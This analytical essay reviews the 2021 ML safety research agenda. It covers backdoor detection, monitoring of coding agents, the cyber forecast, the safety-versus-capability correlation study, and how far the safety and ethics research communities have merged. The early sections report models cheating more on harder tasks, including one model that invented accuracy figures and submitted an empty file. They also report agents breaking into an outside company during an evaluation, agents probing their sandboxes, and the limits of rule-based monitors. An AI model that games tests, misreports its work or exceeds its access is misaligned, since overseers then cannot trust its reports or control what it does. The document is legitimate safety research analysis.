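Hendrycks and colleagues were especially concerned about backdoors in agents, where a trigger could start "a coherent and destructive sequence of actions". They hoped their proposed backdoor contest would also provide a basis for finding hidden functions in general, including those nobody had planted.

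The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 tested part of this idea. A good score shows that a detector can find the kinds of trigger the organizers chose, but the founders' larger hope depends on whether detectors can also find other kinds.

Gui and Thaman both found a different kind of behavior. Some models in Thaman's benchmark almost never cheated on the standard tasks but cheated more often on harder versions. Difficulty worked somewhat like a trigger, although no attacker had put it there. Suppose a model cheats on one in 200 easy tasks and one in five hard tasks. A customer who tries it on 100 easy tasks has a 61% chance of seeing no cheating, but would almost certainly see some in 20 hard tasks.

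Both researchers found this by giving the models hard tasks and recording what the models did. They didn't need a backdoor detector. In 72% of the cheating cases Thaman found, the model also wrote out a reason for cheating. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It made up plausible figures, submitted an empty file, and described this in its reasoning as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

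These results are a poor test of the founders' hope, because a model that explains its cheating in writing is much easier to catch than one that conceals it. A better test would use language models that had learned to hide something during ordinary training, and auditors who did not know what triggered the hidden behavior. The auditors would also have to examine models that were hiding nothing, because otherwise a detector that flagged every model would get a perfect score.

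Confirming that the behavior had been removed would need a separate test. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that it might be hard to tell whether an unwanted ability was gone or had only become harder to see. Similarly, if the cheating rate on Thaman's benchmark drops, the model may have stopped cheating or may have found a shortcut that the benchmark doesn't detect.

The 2021 description of the problem holds up well, particularly its advice to look for functions that no attacker had planted. The case for the detectors is weaker, because success on planted triggers would not be enough to show that they work on a model that learned to conceal its behavior by itself.

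### Anomaly detection in today's monitoring

In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues wanted anomaly detectors to warn operators, switch the system to a safe mode and, ideally, identify where the anomaly came from. The evidence at the time came mainly from classifiers given unfamiliar inputs.

Thaman's monitor records every command an agent runs and every file it reads or changes, then checks the record against fixed rules for six kinds of cheating. One rule flags any agent that reads the grader's private files. The monitor doesn't need a description of normal behavior because a person has already decided what is forbidden.

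Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with the monitor on 47. The other three were borderline cases in which an agent had listed the contents of a folder without using them. Thaman also checked 50 unflagged runs and found no cheating. That is a good result for a small sample, but if 2% of unflagged runs contained cheating, a sample of 50 would include none of them about 36% of the time.

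Besides being more convenient, rules suit this job better than the classic detectors because a detector could classify cheating as normal if Gui is right that models learn to cheat in training. It could do the same with deception that began early.

Rules only catch behavior that someone thought to prohibit, and Thaman admits that the monitor may miss strategies that future models invent. The founders wanted anomaly detectors to catch such novel behavior, which rules can miss if they replace the detectors. A company could run both and have a person review behavior that breaks no rule but looks unusual. It would then face the old problem of false alarms, because an agent working on a hard problem does many unusual things for good reasons.

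Either kind of monitor also needs access to the agent's actions, and METR and Redwood Research found a weakness at OpenAI that could have blocked that access.

The monitor in Thaman's benchmark is weak evidence of what AI companies use, but it shows one way to monitor agents without the classic methods. It uses written rules where the founders expected statistical detectors. The 2021 idea of an operator who receives alerts and can step in has lasted, and OpenAI's new rules on alerts and pauses closely resemble it.

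### The cyber forecast

The founders were least sure about the risk of cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that "the severity of this risk is speculative", but they took it seriously because neural networks were quickly learning to write code and very few researchers were applying deep learning to computer security.

Five years later the danger was no longer hypothetical, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, an outside company, during an evaluation. The 2021 paper's section on cybersecurity covers people who use ML to attack others or who take control of an ML system through insecure software, but the break-in was closer to the paper's warnings about agents that pursue an objective in ways nobody intended. It therefore combined two risks that the agenda had put in separate areas.

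Severity is also harder to measure than ability. Tests can show which attacks a model can carry out, but the damage also depends on the defenders. If attackers use models to try twice as many targets while defenders use them to fix half the vulnerabilities, the number of successful attacks may stay the same. One break-in at an AI company isn't enough to tell which side is gaining.

This prediction has held up best of the four, but it is the least useful for judging whether reliability methods carried over, because here the founders proposed new defensive tools, such as models that find and patch insecure code. Gui's experiment relied on an older protection, an isolated environment, which held when some agents tested its limits. Gui notes that on a programmer's own computer, the same searches could have reached other projects and stored passwords.

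## Whether safety can be measured apart from capability

Developers can make a learned reward harder to exploit by using a larger reward model. But larger networks are also better at most other things, so a safety researcher who uses one may end up doing the same work as a colleague who only wants more powerful AI. To avoid this, the founders of ML safety had a rule that safety researchers should make AI safer without raising its general ability.

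The rule was one of the three pillars of Pragmatic AI Safety, and Woodside and Hendrycks explained it in the fourth essay. They defined a "capabilities externality" as an increase in general ability that is a side effect of safety research. General ability includes prediction, reasoning, planning, efficiency and following clear instructions, but not specialized skills such as modeling the climate. The rule mattered more as more people joined the field.

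### The balance between safety and capability

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* illustrates the rule with three models on a graph of general ability against a safety score. Model A is the researcher's starting point, model B has the same general ability but a better safety score, and model C is better than A on both. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard B as a clear improvement. They are unsure about C because a more intelligent model may make fewer mistakes but can also do more damage.

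They also plotted real image classifiers by their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and by how well they detected anomalies. More accurate classifiers were usually better detectors, so a researcher could raise the safety score just by building a better classifier. Some methods improved detection more than this trend predicted, with little change in accuracy. Woodside and Hendrycks estimated from the trend that even a classifier with perfect accuracy would score only about 88% at detecting anomalies, where guessing scores 50%, so better classifiers alone would not solve the problem.

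Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to report how each new method affects both a safety measure and a measure of general ability, such as ImageNet accuracy or the reward an agent earns in Atari games. Suppose a method raises a classifier's anomaly-detection score from 80% to 86% and its accuracy from 76% to 76.1%. The method has improved safety with almost no change in general ability. If accuracy had risen to 84%, much of the safety gain might come from the better classifier, and the researcher would have to compare the result with an ordinary classifier that is also 84% accurate.

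Even a method like model B can speed up AI indirectly, because companies are more willing to release a system that seems safe. Woodside and Hendrycks thought this effect was very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. They added that anyone who refused to accept any such effect would also have to stop discussing existential risk, since the discussion draws attention and investment to AI.

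### User preferences and honesty

When the founders sorted research topics by this rule, they excluded learning from users' task preferences, such as which of two summaries people choose. People prefer accurate summaries and code that works, so a model trained on their choices becomes more capable as well as more compliant. Translation and search companies had collected such comparisons for years without calling this safety research.

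Truthfulness was a mixed case. Woodside and Hendrycks divided it into accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (stating them with the right confidence) and honesty (reporting them faithfully). A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so is honest but wrong. Teaching it that the capital is Canberra is an ordinary capability gain. If a model already knows this but says "Sydney" because the user seems to expect it, getting it to say what it knows is a gain in honesty.

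The founders therefore counted honesty and calibration as safety goals and accuracy as a capability. The distinction is not perfect. Hendrycks and Woodside admit in the fifth essay that a lie detector could uncover knowledge hidden in a model, and that someone might then use this knowledge to make the model more capable.

They wanted researchers to replace task preferences with more lasting human values, such as wellbeing, impartiality and keeping promises. A model still has to predict the consequences of its actions to act on these values, so they told researchers to use models' existing predictive ability instead of building better predictors for the sake of ethics. Power aversion was the easiest goal to separate from capability, because a model that avoids gaining power has fewer options and so would be somewhat less capable by default.

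These judgments are plausible, but in 2022 the founders supported most of them with reasoning rather than measurements.

### A test across dozens of models

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), published in the NeurIPS 2024 datasets and benchmarks track, examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. The title is their term for presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety. The paper came largely from CAIS, and Hendrycks contributed the idea and made the main decisions about its framing, so it was not an independent test of his views.

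They first collected the scores of 26 chat models and 27 base models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. (A base model is trained to predict text, and a chat model is trained further to answer users.) They scaled each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and put them in a matrix B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

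Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. If PC₁ is the list of weights, model *i* gets

capability score = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores and 78.3% in the base models'. Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% when the rankings are identical and −100% when one is the reverse of the other.

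The same steps work on four imaginary models with two capability benchmarks:

| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting attacks | Not flattering users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 20 | 50 | −1.40 | 35 | 70 | 90 |
| X | 40 | 40 | −1.21 | 42 | 50 | 80 |
| Y | 60 | 70 | 0.76 | 55 | 80 | 60 |
| Z | 80 | 80 | 1.84 | 61 | 60 | 70 |

When two benchmarks tend to rise together, their weights are equal, and the capability score is the sum of the two adjusted scores divided by √2. W's adjusted scores are −1.34 and −0.63, so its capability score is −1.40. The capability score accounts for 92% of the variance here.

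If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models with no ties, Spearman's correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The models rank in the same order on truthfulness as on capability, so the correlation is 100%. For resisting attacks, the squared differences in rank add up to 10 and the correlation is zero. For not flattering users, they add up to 18 and the correlation is −80%, so the more capable models tend to flatter more.

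### What the correlations were

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another among chat models. These are some of the results for chat models, scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
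| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG attacks | Refusing harmful requests despite a computer-generated suffix | −28.4% |
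| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability, and many also correlated with the amount of computation used in training. For TruthfulQA, the correlation with training computation was 83.1%, so a company could probably raise its score on TruthfulQA just by training a bigger model.

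The founders' 2022 judgments held up fairly well. Benchmarks of user preference and TruthfulQA behaved like capability benchmarks. Hendrycks and Woodside had suspected that dishonesty might become more useful to more capable models, and the sycophancy result fits that suspicion.

Scores on ETHICS, a benchmark Hendrycks helped create, were among the most closely correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS tests moral knowledge, while the sycophancy benchmark tests how models tend to behave. Hendrycks and his 2021 coauthors had made a similar distinction with their example of sociopaths.

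For calibration, the result depended on the formula. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It is the sum of two terms:

calibration error² + average of *p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of answers that are right at each level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Another model is always 95% confident and right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its score is 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925, which is better because lower scores are better. When Ren and colleagues compared language models on a general-knowledge test, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. The calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

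These figures are imprecise. With 26 models, two unrelated measures will show a correlation stronger than 39%, positive or negative, about one time in 20. Eight of the 26 chat models also came from one family, Qwen1.5, so the 26 were not independent cases. Some results changed a lot with base models, although Ren and colleagues write that the results generally changed little. The correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) was −31.4% among chat models and −79.2% among base models. Base models are not trained to refuse, so the more capable ones may just have been better at carrying out harmful requests.

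The study also left out anomaly detection and backdoors because they lacked well-established benchmarks. The 2021 agenda had given both its highest rating for importance.

### Objections to the test

A safety property can matter a great deal even if it improves with capability. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they would rather have safety researchers focus on problems "that aren't solved with scale", in the words of the forum summary of their paper, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. They appeal to the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods which make good use of growing computing power tend to replace methods tuned for a fixed amount.

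A high correlation does not show that scale will solve a problem, though. If successive models make dangerous mistakes in 20%, 10% and 5% of cases, the correlation is perfect, but 5% may still be far too many. In the founders' own ImageNet example, anomaly detection improved with accuracy, but on their reading of the trend it would have reached only about 88%. In 2022 they took this as a reason to work on anomaly detection, while a grantmaker who applied the 2024 advice mechanically might have taken the correlation as a reason not to fund that work.

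A correlation across models also doesn't show what a method does to one model. Suppose a new training method raises the truthfulness score of each of the four imaginary models by 20 points without changing its mathematics or reading scores. This is what the founders wanted from safety research. But the models stay in the same order, so the correlation between truthfulness and capability is still 100%.

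Ren and colleagues accept that a researcher can use the Brier score to compare calibration methods on a single model, but they worry that others will not keep to such rules. Early researchers on corrupted images used measures that controlled for general ability, but later researchers moved away from them. Ren and colleagues also criticize Google DeepMind for reporting one part of a bias benchmark, BBQ, as a safety measure, although that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability. They prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, as calibration error does. Their concern is a good reason to be suspicious of a company that reports only a higher safety score for its new, larger model, but a weak reason to dismiss a paper that reports before-and-after results on the same model.

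Spearman's correlation also ignores the size of the differences. If the four models had scored 60, 61, 62 and 63 on truthfulness, the correlation would still be 100%, even though the most capable model scored only 3 points above the least capable. In the forum discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a commenter who appears to be one of the authors concedes that a targeted safety method could stand out clearly in such a case, and that the paper should probably have said so. The paper also considers slope, meaning how much a safety score rises with capability, but its main tables list only correlations.

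Part of the study may also have measured the wrong thing. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a 77.7% correlation with general capability, and Ren and colleagues concluded that such benchmarks of scalable oversight are capability benchmarks. But GPQA's creators wanted hard questions so that researchers could study how people might supervise a model that knows more than they do. If a nonexpert answered 60% of the questions correctly alone and 75% after hearing two copies of a model argue about them, the 15-point gain would measure the method of supervision, which the model's own score does not.

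The most important limitation for the founders' purposes is that a correlation does not show which way the influence runs. Their rule was about whether safety research makes models more capable, while the correlations mostly reflect whether more capable models score better on safety. In the fifth essay, Hendrycks and Woodside had treated these as separate questions for each research area. They expected general ability to help models make moral decisions, but thought researchers could work on such decisions without adding to general ability. The ETHICS result confirms the first claim but does not test the second.

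Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for choosing research in ML safety. To show that verbal arguments are unreliable, they list plausible ones for and against most topics. They are right that a benchmark's correlation should be measured, not guessed. But they did not collect and score theorists' predictions, and the founders' verbal arguments of 2022 mostly pointed in the right direction.

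### Research that needs capable models

The rule would be too strict if researchers could study some dangers only by first building more capable systems. *X-Risk Analysis* argues that plenty of important, neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for others to advance capabilities and then study the results. Thaman did much the same, testing models that AI companies had already built to see whether they cheat. Woodside and Hendrycks allowed for an exception if safety research ever became impossible without gains in capability.

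A commenter on the essays was more sympathetic to a narrower rule, that nobody should build bigger models faster in order to study their safety problems sooner. Someone who does this is trying to raise capabilities, so the effect on capabilities is much larger than an accidental one. The commenter called the question complicated and this view only a best guess.

Some companies argue that they should lead the race because their motives are better than their rivals'. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubted that any company could reliably keep a large lead, and thought that even if one could, the resources used to keep it might do more good in safety research. Their argument is of little help to a safety team inside such a company, because the team often has to make the next model both safer and more useful. The team can still measure its effects on safety and usefulness separately.

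### Later evidence and alternatives

Researchers have since asked similar questions about agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks of agents' behavior and reports that 24 measure only safety. An agent that fails at every task could do well on such a benchmark, which is one reason to report both safety and capability scores, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had advised. Several benchmarks also gave preliminary evidence that more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. In several, agents recognized that an action was unsafe and took it anyway, which supports the distinction between moral knowledge and behavior.

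*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) notes that Ren and colleagues measured the broad influence of capability but did not rerun agents under matched conditions. It also cites a check of 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks, which agreed little with one another. If all four had closely followed general ability in the same direction, they would have ranked the models similarly. Their disagreement is evidence that they were not all measuring capability, although they may not have been measuring safety well either.

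A negative correlation is also hard to interpret. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 cannot. That is a sensible judgment about potential harm, but it doesn't mean that GPT-5's developers did worse safety research. To judge their research, one would have to compare GPT-5 with and without its safeguards.

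*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to test whether safety can be measured apart from capability. Researchers would change the personality a model displays and see whether its safety score moves while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stays the same. If so, the safety benchmark is probably measuring something besides competence. The test avoids the problem of comparing different models, but a benchmark whose scores change with personality may still be a poor guide to real harm.

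The audit has also influenced work outside safety. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses it as a template for examining exaggerated or misplaced claims about capabilities in academic papers. This suggests that other researchers found the approach useful, but it does not confirm the correlations, which came from open models released in 2024 or earlier. A benchmark's correlation with capabilities can also change over time. Ren and colleagues think that some adversarial benchmarks measured something distinct from capabilities in earlier models but no longer do.

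### Reliability research by this standard

Some reliability research passes this test and some fails it. Scores on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard, had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. For attacks that use a classifier's own gradients to alter an image, the correlation was −41.8%. Both belong to adversarial robustness, so a topic's name is a poor guide to whether work on it is distinct from capabilities research.

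Judging each method by its effect on a fixed model is fairer, and some classic reliability methods do very well by this standard. Temperature scaling doesn't change which answer a model scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. Adversarial training made image classifiers less accurate. Researchers working on detecting unfamiliar inputs usually leave the model unchanged and look for better ways to use what it has already learned. These methods follow the founders' rule more clearly than much of the work that companies call alignment, since training on user preferences tends to make a model more useful in general.

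But passing the test doesn't show that a method is relevant to existential risk. Several benchmarks of social bias also pass. The test can help a grantmaker reject capabilities research relabeled as safety, but not decide whether a study of calibration, jailbreaks or bias would do the most to prevent a catastrophe.

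## Whether the research communities merged

Two groups of researchers can meet the same criteria for good safety work and still have little to do with each other. To merge, they would have to write papers together, use each other's results and attend the same events. Some reliability and existential-risk researchers did these things before 2021, so evidence for a merger would have to show an increase afterward.

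Several teams have counted and mapped safety papers, but mostly to answer questions other than whether these research communities merged. The most detailed maps measure how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics research.

### One field by definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety is a single field because all its projects aim to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They call this the Safety Conception and compare it with two narrower ones. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

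They ask which concept would be best to have, judging each by whether it explains why typical safety projects belong together and whether using it would help reduce harm. On the first standard, they point out that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no deep connection to catastrophe, so the Catastrophic Conception would exclude much of it. The Engineering Conception would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power, while the Safety Conception includes both kinds of work.

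For the second standard, they imagine a research community organized around each concept. In the one organized around catastrophe, a study of a present model counts only if its author adds the premise that its lessons will carry over to future systems. Two researchers could run the same experiment, and only the one who already worried about catastrophe would think to add it. The organizers of the 2022 NeurIPS workshop had offered prizes for almost exactly this kind of addition.

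This is a good argument for funders and conferences to welcome both traditions, but it doesn't show that researchers from the two work together. Surgeons and sanitation engineers both prevent deaths from disease, yet they rarely need to read each other's papers.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't claim that the merger has happened. They think the concept of AI safety that guides researchers' work is often narrower than the one researchers say they use. They also recommend shared venues for work on social and catastrophic harms, and want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, which suggests that the field is not yet united.

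### What a broad review found

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh set out to show how much safety research has nothing to do with extinction. On November 1, 2023, they searched two databases of scholarly work, Web of Science and Scopus. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to include three things:

- a term for AI, such as "machine learning" or "AGI"
- a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align"
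- a term connected with a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete"

The search produced 2,666 papers. Another 117 came from following references from 11 influential works. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383.

They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, a classic reliability topic. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", which covers work on agents that tamper with their rewards or resist correction, along with some papers directly about existential risk. The most common type of paper proposed a new algorithm and tested it. About 10% proposed algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments.

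Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older work on the safety of technology and is much broader than existential risk. Their sample supports the claim about breadth. It is weaker evidence of a merger, because a search for "robust" will find a lot of reliability research whether or not the people who wrote it had any contact with alignment researchers. When they mapped which terms tended to appear together, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning and adversarial attacks formed three separate clusters, and a fourth contained broader concerns about people and society.

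Relying mainly on peer-reviewed work also distorts the comparison. Suppose each tradition produces 100 pieces of research, and reliability researchers publish 80 in journals and proceedings while existential-risk researchers publish 20. The review would make the first tradition look four times as large. It would also miss much of the contact between the traditions, because Critch's ratings of research fields, the *Pragmatic AI Safety* essays and many replies to both appeared on forums. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out forums and most preprints.

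The size of the field also depends heavily on the definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, wrote its own because there is no widely accepted one, according to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*. ETO's *AI safety* page counts 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at an American organization, which it gives as 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, nearly 150 times as many as in the review.

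### The distance between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers not mainly about either subject, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

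Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that join two people from the same group. If ten pairs of coauthors include six pairs of safety researchers, two pairs of ethics researchers and two mixed pairs, homophily is 80%. To see whether a figure was high, they shuffled the group labels at random and recalculated it. They also rewired the network while keeping each author's number of connections the same.

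In a network of 4,564 authors with at least two papers each, they report homophily of 83.1%, significantly more than expected by chance. They take this to mean that over four-fifths of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. But the separate figures are 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, so 83.1% cannot be their average. The overall figure may include collaborations between people who had worked on both subjects. These people made up 51% of the authors, which is hard to reconcile with two closed communities.

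Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between authors. Two coauthors are one step apart, and two people who share a coauthor are at most two steps apart.

| Maximum steps | Pairs of safety authors connected | Pairs of ethics authors connected | Safety–ethics pairs connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If authors had been labeled at random, 21.5% of safety–ethics pairs would have been within five steps of each other. The actual share was lower, so the two groups were somewhat separate. Even so, safety–ethics pairs were slightly more likely than pairs of ethics authors to be within five steps. By seven steps, the separation was no longer statistically significant.

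Roytburg and Miller call the connection between the groups extremely fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the groups. The figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence comes from a few people writing a great many papers, as in research generally.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how ethics and safety papers cover each other's field. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and, separately, on how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

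By these scores, 95.4% of the papers were "disengaged". Of the remaining 163, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them and 32 mainly attacked the other field. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores can't show whether it is deliberate. A paper on noisy sensors may leave out ethics research because it isn't relevant. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the later figures are less independent.

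Robustness research did little to connect safety with ethics. About 20% of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness and resistance to attack, but none of the 59 connecting papers did. The connecting papers were more likely to deal with moral reasoning or with how models learn what people value.

### A different gap

Both studies put the two older traditions, reliability and existential risk, together on the safety side, so a gap between safety and ethics is not a gap between those two traditions. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "distributional shift" and "out-of-distribution" along with "corrigibility" and "existential risk". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose their laboratories and researchers partly from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 list that already covered both traditions.

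Such a study could miss a complete split within safety. Imagine 100 collaborations among robustness researchers, 100 among existential-risk researchers, none between the two groups, and 20 between safety and ethics researchers. About 91% of safety researchers' collaborations would be with other safety researchers, and safety would look like a close community.

There is little data on the split itself. For a baseline from before the agenda, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched for papers published from 1985 to 2019 in 11 areas, adjusting each search until about 90% of the results were relevant. Work on adversarial robustness was growing strongly, and work on value alignment was growing from a much smaller base. There were few papers on reward hacking or on interrupting an AI system, which Juric and colleagues associate with long-term goals. They warn that some organizations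 chose not to publish. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, kept most of its work private.

They treated all these topics as parts of one field and divided the technical ones into specification, robustness and assurance, following a scheme from DeepMind's safety researchers. So others had put the two traditions under one heading before Hendrycks and colleagues did.

Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022) examined robustness, interpretability and reward learning as separate areas. In reward learning, a model learns what its objective should be as well as how to meet it. According to Acharya's 2022 summary, they found eight clusters with a significant amount of research. Researchers could use clusters like these to better test whether the communities merged, by checking whether papers on reward learning cited papers on robustness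 more often after 2021.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a plan to compare research habits in at least 30 papers on robustness, safety testing, interpretability and learning from human feedback. In a pilot with ten papers, adversarial testing appeared in all four papers on robustness and safety testing, as one would expect. None of the ten had independent verification. One person rated the papers, and only one paper was about robustness, so the pilot provides almost no evidence about a gap between the communities. The plan counts robustness as a branch of alignment research, which is a sign of how far the vocabulary has merged.

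Roytburg and Miller's data may be the best starting point for a direct test. A researcher could split the safety authors in it into two groups, using terms such as "out-of-distribution" for one and "power-seeking" for the other, and compare how often the two groups co-wrote papers in 2020 and in 2025. The same random-label check would be necessary because both groups grew.

Sorting authors into near-term and long-term groups would be the hard part. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) points out that people use these terms for several differences at once, including when a problem arises and how capable the systems involved are. Someone who studies cheating by today's coding agents because she fears a future AI takeover belongs to one group by subject and the other by motive. Keywords would show only the subject, so whoever sorts the authors would also have to ask them why they chose their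 topics.

### Workshops with organizers from both traditions

People from the two groups had already organized some workshops together. *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022) lists nine organizers of SafeAI, held online from February 28 to March 1. They included John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the aerospace company Lockheed Martin, as well as Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at Cambridge.

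A similar workshop, AISafety, met in Vienna that July. *The IJCAI-ECAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which summarizes the workshop, has eight authors, all of whom had organized SafeAI. A few committed people can keep such a link going for years, so it may be weak evidence about the hundreds of researchers around them.

The ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS took place five months after AISafety. Its organizers came from a narrower range of professions, machine learning and computer security, but they discussed existential risk more openly and at a larger ML conference. The 2021 agenda could in principle have influenced SafeAI 2022, but not the 2019 ICLR workshop, which had also combined near-term and long-term safety.

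More recent contact between the communities is clearest in the International AI Safety Report. Shalaleh Rismani, who asked ML practitioners about methods from safety engineering, was a core writer of the 2026 edition. The writing group also included Stephen Casper and staff from Forethought and Epoch AI, two organizations that study the course of advanced AI. McDermid, Deborah Raji and Alondra Nelson are listed as authors on the 2025 edition, as are Mantas Mazeika and Dawn Song. That list therefore includes both several critics of technical AI safety and people who helped build the ML safety program.

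The report was an international project that sought out people with different views, so its author list reflects the organizers' invitations more than the contributors' own choice of collaborators. Large reports also distort studies of coauthor networks, because a report with 100 authors creates 4,950 pairs of coauthors, many of whom may never have spoken to each other.

### What became of the participants

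The most useful evidence would come from people who took the ML Safety course, presented at the workshop or won a grant. No public follow-up of any of these groups seems to exist. CAIS's evaluators proposed comparing participants' publications with those of similar people who did not take part, but nobody appears to have done it.

The estimate of the workshop's effect depends heavily on the comparison group. Suppose the share of workshop authors' papers that dealt with deception or power-seeking rose from 10% before 2022 to 30% by 2026, while the share among similar authors who had not attended rose from 10% to 26%. The workshop could then account for only 4 of the 20 percentage points, and even those might be due to authors who had already decided to change subject and attended for that reason.

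Comparing accepted authors with rejected ones would reduce this problem, but the 2024 workshop that CAIS helped run rejected only 17 papers. The National Science Foundation's grant program might allow a better comparison, since applicants who narrowly missed funding probably resemble those who narrowly received it.

A study of publications would also miss some of the careers that matter most. A student who takes the course and then joins an AI company's safety team may never publish again, and would then appear to have left the field.

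### Shared authors, citations and terms

A researcher can write about both reliability and existential risk without the program having led her to do so. Steinhardt and Schulman, for example, connected the two subjects in the 2016 list, five years before the agenda. An author counts as evidence that the program brought the communities together only if she started in one tradition, encountered the program, and then worked with people from the other tradition.

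A citation shows that an author knows of a work, or at least wants to mention it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and notes that it contains no direct discussion of existential risk. A citation count would include this citation as a link between the traditions, although the citation points out a difference between them. Citations are better evidence of a merger when the later paper uses the earlier one's method. If an alignment researcher ran a standard anomaly detector on a deceptive model and reported whether it worked, reliability research would have contributed something to the study of existential risk, even if the detector failed.

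Shared terms are the weakest of the three kinds of evidence for a merger. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that words for catastrophic risk, unfamiliar inputs and backdoors appeared in safety papers but hardly ever in ethics papers. The same safety papers did not necessarily use all of these terms, however. People can also adopt a word such as "robustness" or "alignment" because funders and reviewers like it.

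All three could have increased since 2021 even if ML safety had no effect. Soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a reliability researcher who wanted to know why a chatbot's safeguards failed could run experiments on the same model as an alignment researcher who wanted to know whether it would deceive its users. AI companies were also hiring people from both groups. Either development could have led people who had never heard of the 2021 agenda to write papers together.
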